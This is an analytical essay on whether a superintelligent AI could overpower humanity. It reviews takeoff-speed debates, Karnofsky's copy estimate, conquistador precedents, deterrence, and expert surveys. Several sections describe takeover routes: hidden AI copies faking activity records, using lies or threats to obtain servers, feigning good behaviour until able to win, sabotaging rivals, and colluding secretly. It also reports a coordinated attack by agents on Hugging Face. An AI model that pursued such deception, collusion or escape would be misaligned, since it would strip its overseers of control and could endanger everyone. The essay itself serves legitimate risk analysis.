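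They also disagreed about how much a machine would have to improve to take over the world. Hanson reasoned that a machine able to take over a world of roughly 10^10 people must be about 10^10 times as capable as one person, measured by something like economic output. Since the machine would start out far less capable than a person, he guessed that its capability would have to grow by a factor of 10^20. That is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours if the growth took a week.

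Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of growth before the critical point, after which a hundredfold to millionfold improvement might be enough to develop nanotechnology. He added that his argument would still hold if the leap took two years. Spread over two years, that improvement would require the machine's capability to double only every 5 to 16 weeks, which is much easier to believe. But a slower leap is also easier to stop. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

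*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later passage in which Hanson describes a small team with tiny resources that finds one big innovation in AI software. Today's leading projects don't fit that description, because they belong to companies with huge data centres. A company that already owns a good share of the world's AI computers needs a much smaller leap than Hanson's 10^20. But it also has thousands of employees who could leak its secrets, and governments are watching it.

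The AI's owners might miss the leap anyway. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one person objects that an AI becomes extremely intelligent only after the leap, so its intelligence can't explain why nobody noticed the early growth. The reply is that developers often don't know what a model can do before or during training, or even for a while afterwards. This could easily explain how a company might overlook a few weeks of growth, but it is a poor explanation for two years, since by then the company would have been using and selling the system.

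### A lead of six months

Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead tends to grow if earlier wins help a firm to win again, or if the first firm can easily grab a valuable resource and defend it. It tends to shrink if firms share standards, buy parts from one another or leak information. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several, including that an AI might take over poorly protected computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

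A small calculation shows how much leaks matter. Suppose that without any copying, the leader would gain one doubling on its rivals each year, and that the rivals copy enough to close a share *s* of the gap each year. The gap *G*, counted in doublings, stops growing when

*G* = (1 − *s*)(*G* + 1), or *G* = (1 − *s*) / *s*

If the rivals close half the gap each year, the gap settles at one doubling, so the leader stays about twice as capable. If they close only a tenth, it settles at nine doublings, and the leader is about 500 times as capable. A rival that stole the leader's whole program would close the gap at once if it had enough computers to run it.

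The speed of growth matters at least as much. The table shows how far ahead a leader would be if its rivals always reached the same point six months later.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

The second premise is therefore most plausible if AI improves explosively. If it improves slowly, a six-month lead is just an ordinary commercial advantage.

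In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects AI to advance gradually because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. Slightly weaker AI would already transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and armies almost as strong. On this view, the first superintelligence would face companies and governments with AI only slightly weaker than itself.

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling starts. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even this "slow" takeoff would bring faster world growth than any in history. AI Impacts checked whether each past doubling had likewise followed one that took no more than four times as long. It found no exception since about 3000 BC, though estimates of ancient output are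 very rough.

Christiano isn't certain that the rise will be gradual. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats him as Hanson's successor in the debate and reports that he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

A gradual takeoff would give people warning and better tools, but it wouldn't guarantee that the leading developers stay close in capability. If AI first doubled in capability every two years, then every six months and then every month, a developer with a six-month lead would go from 1.2 times its rival's capability to 64 times, without any sudden jump. Economic growth may also give little warning. If hospitals and offices take years to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a dangerous system could exist before the world's total output had risen much.

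### Turning a lead into control

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but it did not use those four years to take control of the world. American leaders had many reasons not to try. Their big lead in one technology also did not give them the means, since they had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and the Soviet Union had a huge army in the middle of Europe.

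An AI project might face harder opponents, because several countries now keep nuclear missiles on submarines. A machine trying to rule by force would have to find and disable the submarines, or accept the destruction of many of the power stations and factories it depended on. Barak and Edelman complain that AI safety research has neglected deterrence, which they credit with preventing nuclear war between Russia and the United States. Researchers have mostly assumed that the machines would be too powerful to deter.

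However, a machine that aimed to protect its lead might not have to defeat any army. It could break into its rivals' data centres, damage their training runs and wait until its advantage was overwhelming. This sabotage would take far fewer resources than a war, and the victims might blame ordinary bugs, whereas they would notice an invasion. But it would work only if the rivals had poor security.

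### People with machines of their own

Barak and Edelman think people could get most of the benefits of AI from systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program that passes a set of tests. For people to lose control, they argue, AIs with long-term goals would have to be the only powerful ones in several important fields. Otherwise, even if somebody built a powerful AI with long-term goals, people could defend themselves with short-term systems that were just as good.

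They give two reasons to expect this defence to work. Engineers may be able to extract the useful parts of a powerful system without its long-term goals, since researchers have already begun to identify such parts inside neural networks. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took people thousands of years to discover. Short-term AI could also help engineers write software with a mathematical proof that certain kinds of attack will fail.

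Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" would extend this arrangement to a whole economy. One service might design a chip, another test the design, and a third look for ways to sabotage it. Each would get a limited task, a budget and a deadline. Together the services could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, but people would decide what to ask for and which results to use.

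Customers may prefer a single agent to Drexler's economy of many services, because giving one agent a goal and leaving it to work is often cheaper than coordinating twenty services. AI companies now sell agents for that reason. A general who consulted his advisers before every move might also lose to one who let a machine command directly. Drexler's economy seems technically possible, but competition could push people away from it unless they had strong reasons to keep it. But most of the agents on sale still do limited jobs for someone who checks the result, so the two arrangements differ less in practice than they seem to.

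In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues more broadly that defences would improve too. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, an AI secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen biological weapons and then sets them off. Buterin objects that the scenario lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay much the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a world with such medicine would also have far better ways to detect a new virus, clean the air in buildings and treat the infected. He expects similar progress in computer security, and thinks people could resist manipulation with AI systems that run on their own devices and serve only them.

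This is a strong objection to any scenario in which only the attacker makes progress. However, defenders face more bottlenecks than attackers do. An attacker needs one laboratory, but air filters protect a country only after workers have installed them in millions of buildings. Buterin's defences could be technically excellent and still arrive five years late. His argument is most convincing if governments start installing the defences before they know of a particular threat.

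The defenders also have to keep succeeding. A comment on *The Argument for Near Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* points out that if the first very capable AI turns out to be safe, all the later ones must be safe too, or the existing ones must be able to stop them. Suppose that developers build 100 such systems and each has an independent 1% chance of turning against people. The chance that at least one does so is

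1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A single rebel would then face 99 loyal systems of about the same ability. Whether they could stop it depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. They could probably devote more resources than the rebel to a contest of hacking and repairing, but they might do little about a biological virus that it had already released.

### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky thinks AI systems could defeat humanity even if no project is ahead of the others and no machine is smarter than a person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he asks readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate, "for some weird reason", to overthrow humanity, and he saves the question of why they would for later essays. He then calculates how many such systems there might be.

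His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing human-level AI might need, partly by comparing it with the brain. Karnofsky assumes that developers use 10^30 operations to train the first AI able to do whatever a person can do from a computer, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for

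10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years. The company could run one copy for that long, or about 317 million copies for one year each. If training took a year, the company could start all these copies on the same computers as soon as training ended.

Karnofsky says this number is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies might do more work than the same number of people, since software doesn't sleep. If each copy worked at a human pace for all 8,766 hours of the year, 317 million copies would do as much work as 1.4 billion people working 2,000 hours each.

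The estimate is sensitive to both inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 operations a second, with the training figure unchanged, the company could run only 32 million copies. Karnofsky says that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would give a larger total, because training would then take much more computing power. The calculation also leaves out the memory each copy needs. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million automated researchers at OpenAI is about a sixteenth of Karnofsky's number.

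Even 20 million skilled workers could earn a lot of money, and Karnofsky expects them to spend it on more computers. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the computers they already had. He thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions.

People could try to switch off the servers, so the copies would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests they might use money, lies or threats to get people to rent buildings for them, or fake their activity records so that a company's data centre seemed to be doing its normal work. They would behave well until they had a good chance of winning, much as people who want a revolution often don't revolt when they have no chance of success. Restricting AI to a few machines might not help, because one escaped copy could rent or hack into idle computers and multiply there.

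The calculation is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a godlike machine could threaten humanity. But the copies would start without land, weapons or legal rights, in buildings whose owners could cut the power. At every step from renting a server to defeating a state, they would need people to either miss what they were doing or choose to help. Much of Karnofsky's conclusion also depends on the assumption that the copies would cooperate. A billion people who agreed on everything could overthrow most governments, but real populations never agree on everything.

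### Whose side would the machines take?

Karnofsky responds to the objection that companies and governments with their own AI would hold one another in check. He says this helps only if the AIs stay loyal to their owners. If the AIs prefer to cooperate with one another, the outcome depends on their combined strength compared with that of all people, however evenly the owners had divided them up.

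Barak and Edelman doubt that so many systems would join the same side. A system's long-term goals have to arise from its training, and they argue that people would lose control only if every powerful system developed roughly the same goal. This condition is stricter than necessary, because allies often want different things. Two AIs with unrelated aims could make a deal if both expected to do better without human control. This happens in *AI 2027*, where the leading American and Chinese systems secretly agree to build a joint successor.

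Such a deal is more likely if the systems are similar. Suppose five AIs guard a power grid and each has a 10% chance of siding with an attacker. If the chances are independent, all five will do so once in 100,000 cases. If the five are copies of one model, they will probably make the same choice, so the chance that all five side with the attacker is close to one in ten. Drexler therefore recommends using systems with different designs, training and information, and limiting what they can remember or tell one another. This would be hard to arrange if a handful of companies supplied nearly all the world's AI.

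According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents acted together in July 2026 in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is good evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate on something their developer doesn't want, so it would be unwise to assume that separate copies will restrain one another. But the agents were all OpenAI's and may have cooperated partly because they were so alike. The attack is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's systems would side with those of Google or a Chinese company against their users. It is also not evidence of power over states, because a group that can break into a company's computers may still be unable to hold territory, supply an army or stop a government from cutting off its electricity.

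A large conspiracy of AI agents is harder to keep secret than a small one, because any member could report it. If a million agents were plotting and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting the plot, people would receive about 100 warnings. But copies of one model might all stay silent for the same reason, which is another argument for using different models.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Past conquests offer some evidence about how much power a takeover requires. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo criticises what he calls a simplistic model of military conflict, which assumes that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined. He had earlier described three counterexamples in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

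| Commander | Own force | Target | Local help | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men at first | Aztec Empire, several million people | 80,000–200,000 warriors by the last battle | 1519–1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers at first | Inca Empire, larger still | Some Inca generals and puppet rulers | 1532–1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Allies he found in local conflicts | 1506–1513 |

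Cortés knew little about Mexico when he landed. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, defeated a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. Pizarro, who probably learned from this, promised the Inca emperor a peaceful meeting and captured him there. Afonso had fewer cannons than his enemies in several battles. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with somewhat better technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a much larger one, even if it knows little about its target and is fighting internally.

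A reader objected that he had left out the main cause, disease. Smallpox and other infections from Europe killed a large part of the population of the Americas. The Inca Empire had just been through a civil war that began after an epidemic killed the emperor and his successor. The reader added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. The obvious difference was that Africans were already immune to the diseases Europeans brought.

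Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he dropped that limit after reading three long history books. Afonso is his best evidence, since plague did not help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. Even in Mexico, an epidemic that cut Aztec strength by 90% would not by itself explain how 500 men could beat an empire of millions. But an army that loses 90% of its soldiers can lose much more than 90% of its strength if its commanders are among the dead. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies, though.

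Cortés's allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of his army. Most of the others were local people with their own reasons to hate Aztec rule, so the battle was closer to a rebellion with Spanish help than to a conquest by a tiny force. Yet the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and ended up in charge. Kokotajlo sensibly concludes that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that become the real rulers by the end.

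He is less convincing when he says the conquistadors didn't have many failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose force Cortés had defeated on the coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea to his rivals' trade. The Spanish advantage in weapons was also larger than "somewhat better technology" suggests, because the Aztecs had no horses, guns or steel.

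The conquerors relied heavily on surprise. The Incas apparently did not know how Cortés had captured the Aztec emperor 13 years earlier, and Pizarro was able to use almost the same trick. People today, by contrast, have read many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a failed attempt by one AI would put people on guard against the next. The three conquests are evidence that an attacker doesn't have to be stronger than all its opponents together, but they also suggest that an attacker with few resources needs opponents who are divided and don't know what it wants.

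### Cleaner fish and comparative advantage

Most encounters between the strong and the weak don't end in conquest. On coral reefs, small fish called cleaner wrasse swim into the mouths of much larger fish and eat their parasites. The larger fish could swallow them but usually don't, because a live cleaner can remove more parasites later. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism, and it doesn't require goodwill from either one.

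Species can also live side by side because they need different things, and Hanson's list of factors includes whether competitors can each adapt to a different niche. Machines run on electricity rather than food, but they and people both use land, water, metals and energy. When two species depend on the same scarce resource, the better competitor often drives out the other.

Trade gives a more exact reason for hope. In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 10 bridges in an hour, while a person can write one report or inspect one bridge. If the AI gives the person five reports for each inspection, the person gets five reports for an hour's work instead of one. The AI also gains, because it can write five reports in three minutes but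 would need six to inspect the bridge.

Ricardo's result doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. The United States had around 26 million horses and mules at their peak early in the twentieth century, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some work, but once tractors were cheap, that work was worth less than the hay they ate.

Trade also assumes that neither side can simply take what it wants. Let *T* be what a machine gains from trading with people, *V* what it would gain by seizing everything they own, *C* the cost of fighting, and *p* its chance of winning. Attacking is more profitable than trading if

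*pV* − *C* > *T*

With *V* at 100, *T* at 30 and *C* at 40, the machine should attack only if its chance of winning is above 70%. If robots can do nearly all the work, *T* might fall to 5, and better weapons might reduce *C* to 10. The machine should then attack if its chance of winning is above 15%. A machine that cared about people or about keeping its promises would need a much better reason to attack, and nuclear deterrence could make *C* so large that no attack was worthwhile. But a machine that cared about neither would gain most from peace while it still needed people to repair its power stations and make its chips, and would gain less as robots learned to do those jobs.

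## What surveys and organised debates show

People who survey AI researchers usually ask when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. They seldom ask how powerful it would be, so nobody knows what share of researchers thinks a superintelligence could overpower humanity.

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe don't show how powerful researchers think a superintelligence would be, because they combine views about its power with views about whether it would turn against humanity. One researcher might be certain that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but see only a 10% chance that it would try. Another might see a 50% chance that it would try and a 20% chance that it would then succeed. Both would report a 10% risk, although they disagree widely about how powerful a superintelligence would be.

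Interviews sometimes address the question more directly. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says Kokotajlo expects that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say, so the interviews can't show how common this view is.

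### From human level to superintelligence

Researchers were already divided about machine takeover in the early 1970s, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

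In their own survey, from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They told people to assume that such a machine would exist one day. They then asked how likely it was that machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions" would follow within 2 years, and within 30 years. They received 170 responses from four groups:

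| Group | Response rate | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All four groups | 31% | 10% | 75% |

People at conferences on artificial general intelligence strongly influenced the overall figure of 75%. They gave 72 of the 170 responses and had chosen to attend events about building such machines. The most cited researchers put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years at 50%. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average, compared with 24% for the conference group.

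Müller and Bostrom's question compares the machine with each human separately, not with humanity as a whole. People who expected such a machine could therefore still disagree about whether it would be a useful employee or a threat to governments.

AI Impacts has asked similar questions since 2016 in its surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In 2022, 738 people took part, about 17% of those invited. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" was 10% within 2 years of human-level AI and 60% within 30 years. AI Impacts explained that "vastly better" could mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine no cleverer than a person would count if it did the same work at a hundredth of the cost. Such machines would be enough for Karnofsky's argument, because cheap machines can be very numerous, but not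 for Yudkowsky's, which requires machines cleverer than people.

The 2022 participants were more confident about the effects of AI. Their median estimate was an 80% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, within 30 years of human-level AI. Some of them evidently thought that machines could transform the world without being vastly better than people.

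AI Impacts also asks about an intelligence explosion. Its survey presents the argument that if AI did nearly all research, it would speed up its own improvement, and that within five years this could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. In 2022, 54% of participants thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. This is good evidence that many AI researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but not that most expect one, because the 54% includes everyone who chose "about even". The result also doesn't show who would control the new technology.

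AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a later round in which 2,778 researchers answered almost identical questions. *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides about that survey, lists seeking power and improving their own design among the traits that participants least expected of future AI systems. Both traits are central to Bostrom's takeover story. But a researcher could expect a machine to be very powerful without expecting it to seek power, since its owners might give it power deliberately.

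### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after excluding responses from people it had invited by mistake.

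Participants estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. But when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the latest estimate for tasks. This is strange, because a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every job. The researchers don't know why the answers differ so much, though the wording may explain some of the gap. It suggests that many participants haven't thought through what a machine that can do everything would mean.

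In the best-known question, participants estimate the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 participants gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The answers behind these averages vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that in 2023 the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' answers probably reflect what people have written, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. People who ask a chatbot about the risk may therefore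 think that experts agree.

With a response rate of 10%, the results could be skewed if people who worry about AI were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations don't mention risk and that participants are paid. In 2023, only about 10% of participants said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. This is strong evidence that the result did not come from a small group of very worried people.

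The latest survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The answers were about 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect any of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

People also find it hard to express small probabilities. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. AI researchers are presumably better with numbers, but the difference is so large that their 10% is best read as a sign that many of them think the risk is serious, rather than as a measurement.

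Researchers can take existential risk seriously without it being what worries them most. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A person can, without contradiction, give a disaster a 10% chance and worry more often about something she thinks is certain.

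A newer but much smaller poll, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, asked 103 AI researchers about superintelligence by name, defining it as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought building one would take a fundamental breakthrough. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. Nearly two-thirds found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

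Even if the 103 researchers were a random sample, these percentages could easily be off by ten points in either direction. The answers also suggest that many researchers worry more about people using AI than about AI acting alone. When Cybernews asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose effects on society, including the concentration of power in a few companies.

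*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar worry among 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought the centralisation of power had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But the researchers counted a loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than human disempowerment.

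### The forecasting panel

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters for predictions. In 2025 it described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a helpful assistant but doesn't transform anything. In the rapid one, it does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. This question is unusually relevant to the dispute about power because it concerns what AI would achieve.

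FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But it had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like that scenario. The average answer could be 23% even if no expert saw any chance of rapid progress. This would happen if every expert was sure that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of the others to call it rapid. FRI corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

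*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That seems closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity than to nanofactories and Dyson swarms. However, the experts disagreed widely about what AI could do. When asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of hard mathematics problems) by 2040, a quarter of them said around 81% or higher and another quarter said around 30% or lower. They answered before GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath, which would presumably raise both figures.

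In 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These dates are much later than those of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, but again they concern when AI will arrive, not what it could do afterwards.

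FRI also asked in spring 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published on Insider.gr, introduces this question by saying that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high. Killing 10% of humanity is a more precise standard than "disempowerment". But terrorists might do it with an AI that has no aims of its own, so even this question doesn't isolate what a superintelligence could do.

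Cunningham and colleagues report a forecast of something closer to an intelligence explosion. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would triple by 2029. This would be a large acceleration, but much smaller than the runaway growth Yudkowsky has in mind.

### Tools and agents

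Surveys of probabilities and dates reveal little about why people disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out by asking AI experts which statements they agreed with and which ideas they had heard of. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

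Field found that beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophes.

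The table gives some of the results. The averages run from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement, in brief | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
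| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The statement about turning off badly behaved AIs comes closest to the question of power, because anyone who rejects it must think a machine could sometimes prevent people from doing so. In this sample, safety researchers rejected it almost unanimously, while the other groups were divided. Safety researchers and academics differed much less on whether machines would develop a drive to preserve themselves.

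The clusters are tendencies, not separate camps. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, at least 20% agreed with both. A person can consistently think the danger is real and still find *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* too gloomy.

Field then tested how well people knew four concepts from AI safety. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably. Scalable oversight means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

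| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

(The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

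People who knew about these ideas tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research rather than disagreeing with it.

The numbers are too small to support much of this. If all 111 people answered, about 26 knew scalable oversight, and 15% of 26 is about four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23. Its square is 0.053, so differences in knowledge account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The safety researchers' averages are all exact sevenths (1.29 is 9/7, and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests that only seven of them rated these statements. Most had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field, so they may not be typical of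 the profession.

It is also unclear whether learning about instrumental convergence makes people worry, since people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Field tested this by giving each participant one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. However, only 87 people were left at that stage, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest effect. A short passage is also a weak substitute for years of reading.

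AI Impacts' data are better evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. In a sample 25 times as large as Field's, people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else. Field's survey is mainly useful for showing which beliefs go together, and isn't a reliable guide to how many AI experts hold each view.

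### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The worried participants were mainly specialists in AI and its risks, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, debated them online and looked for future events that would change their opinions.

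Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. These were the median answers:

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

After eight weeks, the worried group still thought a catastrophe was more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did. By then each side knew the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't have been the main reason for the gap.

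The two groups agreed about how capable AI would become. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics a 90% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields. This is some of the best evidence that people can expect equally capable machines and still disagree enormously about the consequences. The sceptics might also have expected the machines to be more obedient, so the disagreement may not have been only about power.

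The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. When FRI asked about very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, a broader category that did not require extinction, the worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently thought that machines could eventually do enormous harm, but that this would take much longer. The apparent dispute over the machines' power may therefore be partly about how quickly they gain it.

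One of the most informative events the groups identified was an independent evaluator, such as METR, finding before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even this would probably reduce their disagreement only slightly. The groups also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof, and no laboratory test could settle that. But FRI had chosen the 22 participants because they disagreed, so people with weaker opinions might have changed their minds more.

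### The joint essay of November 2025

Participants at a July 2025 workshop also tried to find the source of the disagreement. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted it, and the two camps revised it until both could accept it.

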